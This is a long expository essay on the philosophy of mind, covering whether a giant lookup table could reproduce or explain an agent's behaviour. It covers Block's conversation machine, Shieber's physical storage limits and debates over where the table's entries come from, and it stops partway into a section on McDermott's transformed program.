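# Whether a giant lookup table can explain what an agent does

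## What a lookup table is and what the dispute is about

A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each possible input with a response. A system that uses one only finds the row that matches its input and gives the response listed there. In the philosophy of mind and the theory of artificial intelligence (AI), the phrase usually refers to an imaginary table far larger than any in use. It has a row for every course of events that a person or machine could encounter over some fixed period, and each row lists what that person or machine would do. Such a table could in principle produce any behaviour of bounded length.

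Writers disagree about what follows from that. Some have used the giant table to argue that good conversation doesn't guarantee thought. One could also argue more broadly that if a table could do everything an agent does, nobody needs to describe the agent as predicting or choosing anything. One reply is that a table can reproduce any bounded behaviour, so pointing to one explains nothing.

### From a thermostat to a table of histories

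Lecture notes from the University of San Francisco take the thermostat as their example of a simple agent, meaning a thing that perceives some part of the world and acts in it to reach its goals. A thermostat's table can be short enough to print in full:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| below 18 °C | switch the heating on |
| 18 to 22 °C | leave the heating as it is |
| above 22 °C | switch the heating off |

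A reading of 17 °C matches the top row, and the heating comes on. The device does not estimate how long the room will take to warm up.

The table sets out the thermostat's policy. A policy is a function in the mathematical sense. It pairs what a system has observed with what the system does (or with the probabilities of what it does), however the system computes it. Russell and Norvig, in the *Intelligent Agents* chapter of their AI textbook, call this the "agent function" and strictly distinguish it from the "agent program", the concrete implementation that runs inside a physical system. They add that if the agent acts partly at random, an observer would have to try each input sequence many times to find the probability of each action.

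In general, a policy depends on past inputs as well as the present one. Suppose the thermostat can send the boiler only two signals, "on" and "off". At 20 °C the right signal depends on whether the room was last too cold or too hot, so a single row for 20 °C cannot hold both answers. A history-indexed table solves this by having a row for each sequence of inputs so far. The row for "cold, then comfortable" holds "on", and the row for "hot, then comfortable" holds "off". With three kinds of reading, a table that covers the first two readings has twelve rows, three for histories of length one and nine for length two.

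The program that runs such a table is very short. In the version in Pollett's (2022) lecture notes, it adds the latest input to the stored sequence, looks up that sequence in the table and returns the matching action. The program is the same whatever the agent is supposed to do, because everything specific to the agent is in the table's rows.

Russell and Norvig's example is a robot vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The robot perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It sucks up the dirt if there is any and otherwise moves to the other square. A table of this policy indexed by history needs rows for single observations, then pairs, then triples, and so on without end unless the histories have a maximum length. The same policy can be written as a program with three short conditional instructions. Pollett presents both versions and describes the key challenge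 of AI as getting rational behaviour out of "a smallish program rather than a vast table".

The vacuum cleaner's table and its program are behaviourally equivalent up to a limit. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent over a stated range if they give the same responses to every possible input sequence in that range. A table of histories up to a thousand observations long agrees with the short program for a thousand steps, but has no row for the next step.

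Unlike either version of the vacuum cleaner, a predictive agent looks ahead. It works out what each available action would lead to and chooses by comparing the results. For example, a heating controller might have a rule for how fast a room gains and loses heat. The room is at 19 °C and the target is 20 °C. The controller calculates that the room would reach 21 °C after an hour with the heating on and 16 °C after an hour with it off. The first result is one degree from the target and the second is four degrees away, so the controller switches the heating on. It had to calculate both outcomes in order to choose, even though only one of them happens.

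Suppose the controller takes one reading an hour, in whole degrees between fixed limits. Only a finite number of reading sequences are then possible in a day. An engineer could in principle run the controller on every sequence in advance, record its answers in a table, and replace the controller with the table. For that day the two devices would be behaviourally equivalent, meaning they would heat the house in the same way. The dispute is about how to interpret this equivalence.

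### Three claims behind "a table could do it"

Someone who says a table could do what an agent does may mean that a table with the same behaviour exists, at least as a mathematical object. They may also mean that the agent works by consulting a table, or that the table explains the agent's behaviour. People often shift from one of these claims to another, but each needs its own support.

It is easy to show that a matching table exists. Russell and Norvig point out that one could, in principle, construct it for any agent by trying every possible input sequence up to some length and recording what the agent does. They call the table an external characterisation because constructing it doesn't require looking inside the agent.

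Whether an agent consults a table is a question about its internal workings, and two devices can behave the same way even if only one of them contains a table. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 paper in which Alan Turing introduced his test, describes a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless a lever holds it still, with a lamp that lights in one of the three positions. Turing wrote out its behaviour as two small tables, one giving the next position for each combination of present position and lever setting, and the other giving the state of the lamp for each position. The tables are not indexed by history, because the wheel's present position sums up everything in its past that matters, so a handful of entries covers a run of any length. Anyone who has the tables and knows the starting position and the lever settings can predict the lamp, although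 the wheel itself contains only moving parts and no table. Turing then observed that a digital computer with enough speed and storage could use the table for a machine of this general type to mimic it so well that a questioner would be unable to tell them apart.

Even when a system really contains a lookup table, the table may not explain everything about what the system does. The thermostat above does consult its three rows, and the top row explains why the heating comes on at 17 °C. It does not explain why the threshold is 18 °C rather than 10 °C; for that, one has to ask whoever set it. A description can also fit a system perfectly and still be no help. Russell and Norvig remark that one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after perceiving "2 + 2 =", but that this would hardly aid anyone's understanding of the calculator. So describing a system as an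 agent does not always help explain it.

### Two opposed uses of the giant table

The deflationary argument is that, for any agent that seems to foresee and choose, some lookup table would have produced exactly the same actions without foreseeing or choosing. The agent's actions therefore give no reason to speak of prediction and choice, and such talk adds nothing to a record of what the agent does in which circumstances.

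In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy set out a similar argument in order to resist it. He defended ascribing beliefs to machines, including thermostats, but imagined an observer who has the complete listing of a program. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, and the observer can find this out by simulating the program and the environment together, without any concept of belief. McCarthy even granted that ascribing mental qualities is "perhaps never logically required even for humans".

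He nevertheless gave six reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals to a program. An observer who has the listing usually cannot see the program's state at a given moment, and beliefs and goals may be the easiest way to describe the little that can be observed. Simulation may be a billion times too slow, or the observer may not know enough about the environment to start it. An observer can also derive some general statements from a program's beliefs that no finite number of simulations would yield. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the details of the listing, and they are probably closer to what the designer had in mind, which makes faults easier to find. Finally, the best way to describe how two programs differ may be to say how their beliefs differ.

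McCarthy called all these reasons epistemological because they arise from limits on what observers can find out and calculate. The deflationary side can reply that an observer without those limits would seem to have no need to attribute beliefs to the agent. The giant table also makes the challenge harder to meet than it is in McCarthy's version, because a careful reader might find steps of prediction and comparison in a program listing, while the table contains only histories and responses.

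The opposing side accepts that the table exists but denies that its existence is informative. One can write a table for the three-row thermostat, the predictive controller, a chess champion, and a box that emits random noises for an hour. According to the vacuity objection, "a table could do it" is true of every bounded behaviour and so explains none of them.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that a machine would need a separate provision for every situation long predates the computer. In *A Discourse on Method* (1637), René Descartes offered two tests for telling a human from a machine built to look and act like one. The first was speech. He could easily conceive of a machine that asks what we want when we touch it in one place and cries out that it is hurt when we touch it in another, which amounts to a lookup table with two rows, but not one that replies fittingly to whatever anyone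 says in its presence. The second test was range of action. He wrote that reason is a universal instrument, while the organs of a machine "need a particular arrangement for each particular action". He concluded that it was "morally impossible" for any machine to have enough organs to act in every situation in life as reason enables us to.

"Morally" is an old usage. Robert Stoothoff's translation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, has "for all practical purposes impossible". So Descartes's claim about action was about numbers, that no machine could hold so many arrangements. Extending his two-row machine row by row, regardless of the resources required, produces the giant table, and conceiving of that table is enough to challenge his view about speech.

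Later writers used the lookup table to argue against the test proposed in Turing's paper. In this test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether a machine could do well at this test.

Six years later Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and McCarthy used the lookup table to object to this proposal in their preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection of papers they edited. They argued that a machine could pass the test merely by looking up its replies, which is not what anyone means by thinking. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, calls this first appearance of the argument a casual mention. He also quotes their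 conclusion that a definition of thinking must involve something "relating to the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". The philosopher Ned Block gave the argument its first thorough treatment in 1981, imagining a program that converses by searching a store of prepared conversations. McDermott rejects the argument but admits that almost everyone who hears it accepts its conclusion.

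How much the lookup table damages Turing's position depends on what he was claiming. If he meant to define thinking, a single imaginable counterexample refutes the definition. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whose 2009 discussion McDermott reports, answer that Turing offered no definition. They read him as claiming only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the imitation game thinks. A table too big to exist is not a counterexample to that claim. McDermott agrees that Turing offered no definition, but does not see why it should matter what is actually possible.

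Shannon and McCarthy's use of the lookup table is hard to reconcile with the deflationary use. Their objection works only if it matters how a machine arrives at its responses, since otherwise a machine that looks up its replies would be as good a thinker as any other. The deflationary argument starts from the same table but concludes that an explanation of what an agent does can leave out how it arrives at its responses.

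Deciding between these lessons requires knowing more about the table. Where would its entries come from, and how many would even a short conversation require? If such a table existed, would it be intelligent, or would the intelligence belong to whoever or whatever filled it in? What must a statement do, beyond being true, to explain an action? Does it matter that a short program and an astronomically long list can produce the same behaviour? How does a system that predicts and compares work differently from one that retrieves, and could an observer who sees only inputs and outputs tell them apart? The answers also bear on AI systems already in use, whose builders and critics disagree about how much of the output is retrieved.

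## How a table can reproduce any bounded behaviour, and how large it must be

A history-indexed table exists for any system that has a finite number of possible inputs at each step and a maximum run length. With n possible inputs and at most T steps, there are n histories of length one, n² of length two and so on, so the table has n + n² + … + nᵀ rows. The predictive heating controller takes 24 readings a day. If each reading is a whole number of degrees from 0 to 40, then n is 41, and the table for a single day has about 5 × 10³⁸ rows.

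The controller can supply the entries for its own table. But when Block was writing, no program could hold an ordinary conversation for an hour, so people would have had to write the entries for his table.

### Building Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block starts with a Turing test limited to one hour. He calls a sequence of sentences a typable string if people could type its sentences one after another within the hour. The number of letter sequences that someone could type in an hour is finite, so the set of typable strings is also finite, though enormous.

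A team of programmers picks out the sensible strings from this set, those that read as a conversation in which at least one party's contributions make sense. If the interrogator goes first and each party types one sentence per turn, the even-numbered sentences have to be sensible. What counts as sensible depends on the context, so nonsense is a sensible reply if the interrogator asks for it. Block gives his team a very large grant and a long time, and suggests that they write all the replies in the character of one person, such as his Aunt Bertha, to make them convincing.

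The machine stores these strings on tape. When the interrogator types a sentence A, the machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, it finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues until the hour is up. If the programmers' list is complete, there is always a matching string, whatever the interrogator types.

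Block also describes a second version, in which the programmers write only one reply to each possible opening remark, then one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on. This produces a tree that branches wherever the interrogator has a choice. Suppose the interrogator makes three remarks, chooses each from ten options, and could receive any of five sensible replies to each. The first version stores 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 strings, while the tree holds 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 replies. Each further exchange still makes the tree about ten times larger.

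In the tree version, the judge's remarks determine the machine's replies, so McDermott points out that the row labels can omit those replies. In his example, the judge remarks on the sunshine, the machine says that the forecast was for rain, and the judge admits to having lied. The programmers can file the machine's next reply under the judge's two remarks alone, which makes the tree a history-indexed table. The first version must include the machine's replies in the labels, because it picks replies at random and each new one has to fit what the machine said before.

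McDermott adds that the table must store timing as well as words. If a judge asked Aunt Bertha for 347 + 702 and then asked her to divide 40,803 by 203, she would probably take longer over the division. The judge would therefore detect a machine that printed every reply at the same speed or with random delays. To reproduce her pauses, McDermott pairs each reply with a list of times in milliseconds, one for each character. More generally, a table can match only the aspects of behaviour that its author has chosen to record.

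He also notes that the machine works only if the conversation has a time limit fixed in advance and the judges do not compare notes before they decide. If they did, two judges who happened to type the same remarks would discover that they had received identical replies.

### From typing to seeing and acting

A typed conversation is finite because a keyboard has a limited number of keys. Light and sound seem to vary continuously, which would give an agent infinitely many possible inputs and leave no way to list them. Block wants his argument to cover all intelligent behaviour, so he has to show that perception is also finite in the relevant sense.

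For his empirical argument, Block imagines a surface that covers all of someone's sense organs and rounds off every stimulus before it arrives. A stimulus of 0.111… units, for example, might become 0.11. He claims that fine enough rounding will make no difference to the person's brain or behaviour. The rounded values can then serve as the inputs, and only finitely many sequences of them are possible in a finite time. He mentions a similar argument from physics, that no physical system can amplify infinitely small differences, but does not pursue it.

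He relies more on a conceptual argument. Suppose there are Martians who look, act and even process information internally as we do, except that their eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures, each a grid of black and white dots. Their eyes are no reason to deny that they are intelligent. A grid of a given size allows only finitely many pictures, and so only finitely many sequences of pictures in a given time. Programmers could in principle list the sequences and write a response for each, as they did with typed remarks. They could then build a robot that acts as intelligently as a person in every situation just by looking up what to do.

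However, a table for visual input must be far larger than one for typing. A coarse grid of 100 by 100 dots, each either on or off, allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pictures, or roughly 1 followed by 3,010 zeros. A table covering a single picture at this resolution would therefore have more rows than Block's estimate of the number of strings in an hour of conversation.

### Agents that learn

A table can reproduce the behaviour of an agent that learns, human or machine, if it is indexed by the agent's history as well as the present input. Suppose an agent answers a question poorly on Monday and better on Friday. A table indexed only by the present input could not record both answers, but a history-indexed table has a separate row for Friday's question because the agent's history is longer by then. The earliest version of the argument already included this feature. Jack Copeland recounts in his introduction to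 a reprint of Turing's paper that Shannon and McCarthy imagined a machine that looks up a response to each input situation "including past history".

For example, a very simple learner could receive a series of bits and, after each one, answer with whichever value it has seen more often so far, or 0 if the counts are equal. The learner keeps two counters and compares them, while a table that imitates it stores only the first and last columns below.

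| Bits received so far | Number of 0s | Number of 1s | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last two histories end with the same bit but have different answers, because the learner's earlier experience differs. The table matches the learner's answers without changing any of its entries during the run, since each new bit only leads to a different row.

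A table that covers every history of 1 to 30 bits needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2³⁰ = 2³¹ − 2 rows, or 2,147,483,646. The learner needs two counters that never go above 30, so each fits in five binary digits. Extending the run to 31 bits slightly more than doubles the table, to 4,294,967,294 rows, while each counter still fits in five digits.

In principle, a table can also reproduce an agent that rewrites its own rules. Suppose the learner switches to predicting the less frequent bit whenever most of its last ten predictions were wrong. Its history still determines whether it has switched, so each history still has one correct answer. If the agent acts partly at random, the rows can hold probabilities, but the histories must include the agent's past actions as well as its inputs.

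A table indexed by input history cannot account for some changes in a learner. If one of a learner's counters wears out, or a technician replaces its program overnight, that learner could answer differently from another that has received exactly the same bits, and no single row could be right for both. An engineer could count the technician's edits or the state of the parts as further inputs, but that would make the table even larger, and someone would have to foresee every such change to list it.

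Block considers a related case in which the programmers finished their strings last year, so the machine cannot give a normal answer to a question about the latest events in the Middle East. A person would have heard the news outside the test, and nothing typed during the conversation supplies it. Block replies that an intelligent being need not know current events. The programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who knows nothing of the last twenty-five years, which limits the behaviour the table has to match. Or they could go to the much greater trouble of reprogramming the machine from time to time, which replaces the table with a new one.

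A table of histories is finite, so it also can't cover behaviour over unlimited time. An opponent of Block's could therefore demand a test whose length is not fixed in advance. Block answers that people have limits too. Few could pass a test that lasted ninety years and nobody could pass one that lasted five hundred, so intelligence can't require the ability to go on for ever.

Block's opponent can reply that people stop only because of boredom, limited memory and death, and that without these they could go on indefinitely. Block concedes that this is probably true in some sense. But stating it requires separating the mechanisms that process language from memory and motivation. That is the kind of theorising about inner workings that a behaviourist, who defines intelligence by outward behaviour, wants to avoid.

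If the opponent imagines only that people no longer die naturally, Block suggests that a variant of the machine might still match them. If human memory could hold no more than two hundred years of conversation, the programmers might arrange their strings in loops that return to their beginnings after a thousand years. He admits that writing such loops would take far more inventiveness than writing ordinary strings. They would also work only with people who forget, since a being with a much larger memory would find them repetitious.

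### How large the table would be

Block estimates the size of his machine from the psychologist George Miller's figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of these make sense, and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. Raising 10¹⁵ to the 100th power gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. The tree version needs branches only for the interrogator's half of the conversation, which is 50 sentences on the same figures, so it has about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches.

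In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) asks how long a conversation a lookup table could sustain in the actual universe. A judge sees only a few conversations, and storing those few would take very little memory, so Shieber treats a series of tests as a random sample. If a system replies sensibly in 75 of 100 randomly chosen tests, the chance that it could handle fewer than half of all possible tests is about 1 in 500. With 1,000 tests and the same success rate, the chance falls to about 1 in 10²⁷.

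A system using stored replies would need a vast memory to handle even half of the possible tests. English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of likely texts. At a speaking rate of 200 words a minute, each extra second of conversation multiplies that number by about 100,000.

Shieber then estimated how much the universe could store. He allowed one bit for every cube with sides of 10⁻³⁵ metres. Trying to store information in a smaller region would take so much energy that the region would collapse into a black hole. He estimated the size of the universe from the time since the big bang and got fewer than 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A machine with that much storage would run out of replies after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which is less than a minute of speech. The limit is not very sensitive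 to the storage estimate. Even with 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, it would be about 800 words.

*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) refines the earlier calculation. It finds that a store the size of the universe could pass a test of at most 36.6 seconds, or 37.2 seconds if the universe were ten times older. Most of that store would be useless, however, because light could not travel from it to the judge before the test was over, and this reduces the limit to about 27 seconds. Physicists working on quantum gravity have argued that the surface area of a region, not its volume, limits the information it can hold, and on that basis the limit is about 18 seconds. A store one mile in radius that held a terabit in every cubic centimetre would be enough for a test of 5.6 seconds.

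In a blog post, *…“blockhead” argument…*, Shieber says that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds". That limit fits the one-mile store better than the limits set by physics alone. All these times assume conversation at speaking speed, whereas Turing's test is typed. Block's hour works out at about 33 words a minute, and he allows fewer possible sentences than Shieber's figure for English implies. On Block's assumptions, a tree filling 10²⁰⁰ bits would cover thirteen remarks by the interrogator, or about a quarter of an hour. So the limit might be minutes instead of seconds, but neither set of assumptions allows a full hour.

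Shieber's limit applies to a machine that stores a separate reply for each possible conversation. Block suggests ways to shrink the table, such as restricting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. He also points out that most people would get bored and distracted during a long test, so a machine could match them without being perfect. Such a machine might combine a fairly small number of trees with tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning the user's statements into questions.

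Such a trick can handle a great many remarks at once, so Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out the hybrid. But the hybrid is not just a lookup table, because it computes some of its replies. McDermott requires the machine in Block's argument to be exhaustive and not to depend on a vaguely imagined set of tricks.

### Whether it matters that nobody could build it

Block's main answer to the problem of size is that his machine only has to be logically possible, not feasible or even consistent with the laws of nature. He argues against the claim that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He thinks evidence could hardly support this claim as a scientific hypothesis, so it must be an analysis of the concept of intelligence. The analysis fails if one can coherently describe a machine that has the capacity but lacks intelligence, and Block thinks his machine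 fits that description.

Block adds that the machine might be physically possible. He writes that physics does not exclude a region where matter is infinitely divisible, and that the tapes there might fit into a volume the size of a human head. Shieber rejects this because the limit based on surface area holds however finely matter divides. Block's other reply survives this correction: if something does prevent the machine from existing, it is a law of physics, not a law of psychology. Human minds could work exactly as they do now in a world with different physics and enough room for the tapes, so the link between intelligence and sensible replies is not a psychological law either.

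A logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But as McDermott reports, Copeland and Proudfoot (2009) deny in *Turing's test* that Turing offered a definition of thinking. Copeland had already given the evidence in his introduction to Turing's paper. Turing allowed that a machine might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" and still fail the test because it did not resemble a person, so passing the test cannot be what "thinking" means. He also said in a 1952 broadcast that he was not trying to define thinking.

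In the same broadcast, the mathematician Max Newman complained that a program to analyse every possible game of chess would be easy to write but would take thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that this "time factor" was the one question involving all the real technical difficulty. Copeland takes the exchange as a hint of how Turing might have answered the lookup-table argument.

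Shieber accepts Block's logical point that a memorising machine is conceivable and that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He defends the test as evidence, because in the actual universe a long series of passes makes it overwhelmingly unlikely that the system is only retrieving stored replies. Block's conclusion about definitions and Shieber's about evidence can both be true, but Shieber's is the one that applies to machines people might actually meet.

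A defender of the original definition could also add a limit on resources. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert the exponential explosion of search, in which each further step multiplies the work. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used this idea to object to Block at a conference in 1978, saying that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that averts this explosion. McDermott reports a similar later proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek that a program taking the test should also have to be of reasonable size.

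Block replies that this gives him what he wanted, because the definition now refers to how the system produces its replies. He adds that the word "avert" causes a problem on either of two readings. If it means postponing the explosion for long enough to complete the task, his machine, or some economical variant of it, might qualify. If it means avoiding exponential growth altogether, people might fail to qualify, since human thought may use methods that would explode on longer problems and succeed only because the problems people face are short.

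Shieber's version of the condition avoids much of this difficulty. He points out that Block's machine grows exponentially in storage, not in search time, so he requires only that storage not grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. People meet that requirement easily, since they can talk for hours with brains of a fixed and modest size. A pure table does not, and physical limits on storage would soon stop it from growing to cover longer conversations. Block complains that the condition is an ad hoc way to exclude his example, but Shieber answers that it is a precise way of saying that the system must not have memorised its replies.

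Block also describes a machine that a limit on growth would not exclude. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body and calculates how they move, including how the fingers type in response to light from a screen, so it would behave as that person does. If it could run for an hour, the same apparatus might run for ten years, because it only has to keep solving the same equations. Block considers it arguable that this machine does not think either, though he says he lacks the space to make the case. He extends the suggestion to machines that simulate a person's neurons or psychology, but according to Shieber, Block said in 2002 that this went too far.

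## Whether such a table is intelligent, and what accounts for its entries

Block's machine can keep up a sensible conversation for an hour, but Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks that an interrogator could type in the time allowed.
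2. The machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Block calls this conclusion about behaviour "psychologism". It implies that two systems could do the same things in every actual and possible situation while one is fully intelligent and the other has no intelligence.

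Block put the argument in terms of a capacity because he thought this would let a behaviourist about intelligence escape the strong objections philosophers had already raised to behaviourist definitions of pain and desire. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach pointed out that someone who wants an ice cream will take one only if they recognise it as ice cream and have no stronger desire that conflicts with taking it, so the behaviour depends on other mental states. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it. If intelligence is a capacity, an intelligent person who is paralysed, or who chooses to play the fool, still has the capacity to reply sensibly. And although people can fake pain, it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly, whatever the questions, without being intelligent. Block offers his machine as an example of something that could.

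### The grandmasters, the radio and the missing "richness"

Block defends his verdict on the machine with a story about chess. Jones plays two of the world's best grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves in his game against the other, so that the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. The results might make Jones look like a genius, but nobody who knew his method would count them as evidence of his intelligence. Block infers that our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for misleading performances, so he is not giving the word a new meaning.

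Block also compares the machine with a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. That person has to hear each question before answering it. No signal from the interrogator reaches the programmers of Block's machine, who influence its replies only through what they stored. Block therefore credits the machine with a capacity to reply that the radio lacks. This matters to his argument because a behaviourist could easily dismiss the radio as a channel with no capacity of its own.

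Block argues that this reasoning still allows machines to be intelligent, even though people design them all. He says an intelligent machine would probably have general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and what it did with them would be its own achievement, just as people's intelligence is their own even though their parents helped to produce it. But if his conversation machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact conversation. McDermott agrees that a program can do things its author can't, such as finding a forced win in a game that the author could never have seen.

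Block thinks the machine is unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". These examples suggest that the reason is its borrowed replies, but he rejects that explanation in a footnote. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it and nobody had thought of the replies. The programmers' work only explains why the machine seems intelligent.

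So Block's case depends on what the processing lacks, and he admits he can't say much about that. He calls the missing quality "richness" and suggests it may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. But he thinks a counterexample doesn't need a full theory of intelligence. If someone's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, one could reject the definition without knowing what life is.

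The comparison works only if the table is as clear a case as the paper clip. Most people who hear the argument find it clear, but their agreement doesn't identify the feature that makes the difference, and without that it is hard to judge less extreme cases. Block warns against demanding too much similarity to humans. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose psychology works on different principles, and he thinks it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. On his view, at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour does not make something intelligent, but intelligent beings need not all produce it in the same way.

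An opponent might also ask what Block would say if people turned out to work like his machine. He is not sure, but if "intelligence" refers to whatever kind of processing humans do, he would have to call the machine intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist can admit that God would then exist without giving up atheism. Block thinks that common sense and experiments in cognitive psychology count heavily against the idea that people search a store of prepared replies.

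### Could the fault lie in the machine's behaviour?

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. If he is right, the example doesn't support psychologism and instead favours some version of behaviourism. He borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's thought that, as far as psychology is concerned, "there may be chaos inside".

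The machine's behaviour does differ from a person's beyond a single test. It falls silent after its hour is up, its replies don't reflect recent news, and the tree version gives identical replies to judges who type identical remarks. A behaviourist could also argue that using language involves more than producing suitable sentences. Someone who promises to post a letter normally goes on to post it, but a machine connected only to a keyboard and screen cannot.

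Block has an answer to many of these differences. The programmers can make the table longer, or extend it to cover sights and movements so that it controls a robot. Within the range they choose, the table matches the behaviour of an intelligent being by construction. So Ben-Yami needs a difference that remains after every such extension, or a reason to judge a system by what it would do outside the range. One such difference is that the table always ends, but people's lives are finite too, and Block argues that explaining why only the machine's limit matters means appealing to inner mechanisms again.

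### Where the entries came from

Even if the machine is unintelligent, its replies are not accidental. Hal Finney (1997), in the mailing-list post *PHIL/AI*, suggested that a person who converses with the table is really conversing with whatever filled it. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had claimed he could prove that a thermostat with a giant table could maximise anything a computational mind can, with "no mind". Finney imagined filling the table by running a conscious program through every possible conversation and recording its replies. He compared the table to his telephone, which could also converse in natural English and easily pass the Turing test. Nobody attributes the conversation to the telephone, and Finney thought the same should apply to the table. The difference is that the program's reactions have already occurred by the time anyone reads them in the table.

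Finney concluded that the table does not challenge the Turing test, but his answer changes what the test measures. Turing's judge wants to know about the machine in the next room. On Finney's account, a successful conversation shows only that a mind produced the replies somewhere, at some time. Block could accept that and still insist that the machine itself does not think.

Finney's suggestion is more useful for explaining the table's behaviour. The heating controller chose "on" after predicting the room's temperature with the heating on and with it off. If an engineer copies the controller's answers into a table, a device can look up "on" without calculating anything. The heating then comes on because the matching row contains "on", and the row contains "on" because the controller compared the two outcomes when the engineer ran it. The full explanation still includes that comparison, although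 it took place before the table went into use.

The roboticist Hans Moravec went further. According to a post signed "Hal" (1999), *Re: Implementation*, he held that the table is as conscious as the program that filled it. Running the program on every conversation produces the table, and Moravec thought the table contains so much information that it should be possible to work out every detail of the program from it. If so, they are two forms of the same thing, one with a complex program and little data, the other with a simple program and a vast amount of data. Moravec similarly wrote in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), quoted on organism.earth's page *Hans Moravec*, that in mathematical terms one can think of a person or a robot as a compressed version of a script that gives a reply to every input history.

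Hal doubted that a program can always be recovered from its table. A table of replies does not record moods, or answers that the program considered and rejected, and some programs might never reveal their private thoughts in any conversation. A simpler difficulty is that different programs can produce the same table. The learner in the previous section kept separate counts of 0s and 1s, but a program that kept only the difference between the counts could give the same answers. Nobody could tell from the table alone which program had filled it.

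Recording more of the behaviour would rule out some candidate programs. In the same discussion, Moravec (1999), in *RE: Implementation*, proposed running the table in tiny clock ticks, which would let it break a long silence by asking whether anybody was there. Such a table would also record the original program's hesitations. But two programs that behaved identically at every tick could still differ internally, so the table would identify at most a family of programs. If consciousness depends on differences within that family, the table can't show whether the original program was conscious, let alone inherit its consciousness.

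### A table filled by chance

A table could in principle have the right entries without any mind or program having worked them out. Yudkowsky's *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008) discusses such a "giant lookup table" (GLUT) and his "generalized anti-zombie principle" (GAZP). A zombie here is a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no consciousness. The principle is roughly that tracing talk about consciousness back to its source will generally lead to something conscious, even if it is not inside the thing doing the talking.

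Yudkowsky asks how something as improbable as a table that writes philosophy papers came to exist. If someone computed it from a description of a human brain, the table is like a mobile phone that relays a conscious speaker's words. He adds that computing the entries would have created an enormous number of people, most of them driven mad by inputs that bore no relation to what they did. If someone instead generated every possible table at random and then chose a humanlike one, the selection process accounts for the conversation. If the philosopher who poses the thought experiment insists that nobody chose the table and the right one came up by luck, Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher selected it by specifying it. But if someone did draw it by pure chance, he thinks it would not be conscious, since there must be "more to it than inputs and outputs".

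The small learner's table for runs of up to three bits has fourteen rows, each containing 0 or 1. Someone who filled the rows by tossing a coin would have one chance in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, of getting them all right. For runs of up to thirty bits, the chance would be one in 2 raised to the power 2,147,483,646, a number with about 646 million digits.

The origin of a table also affects what a person can infer from the rows they have checked. Suppose an inspector reads a thousand rows of the thirty-bit table and finds them all correct. If the learner filled the table, the inspector has good reason to expect the next row to be correct too. But if the inspector knows for certain that someone filled it by tossing a fair coin, the next row still has only an even chance of being correct. Two tables with identical entries would produce the same behavior, but a user has reason to trust untested entries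 only if the table has a suitable origin.

Yudkowsky and Block both deny that having the right entries is enough, though Yudkowsky's conclusion about the chance table concerns consciousness and Block's concerns intelligence. Yudkowsky mostly looks for a conscious source outside the table, while Block thinks the table is unintelligent whether or not it had a brilliant author, because it does so little with its inputs.

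### McDermott's transformed program

McDermott challenges the assumption that a table must be trivial inside. He begins with three ground rules, one of which is that the table must be exhaustive. For instance, if the judge gives a name and later asks for it back, the machine may not save space by storing the name once and inserting it when needed. It must have separate branches for every name the judge might have typed.

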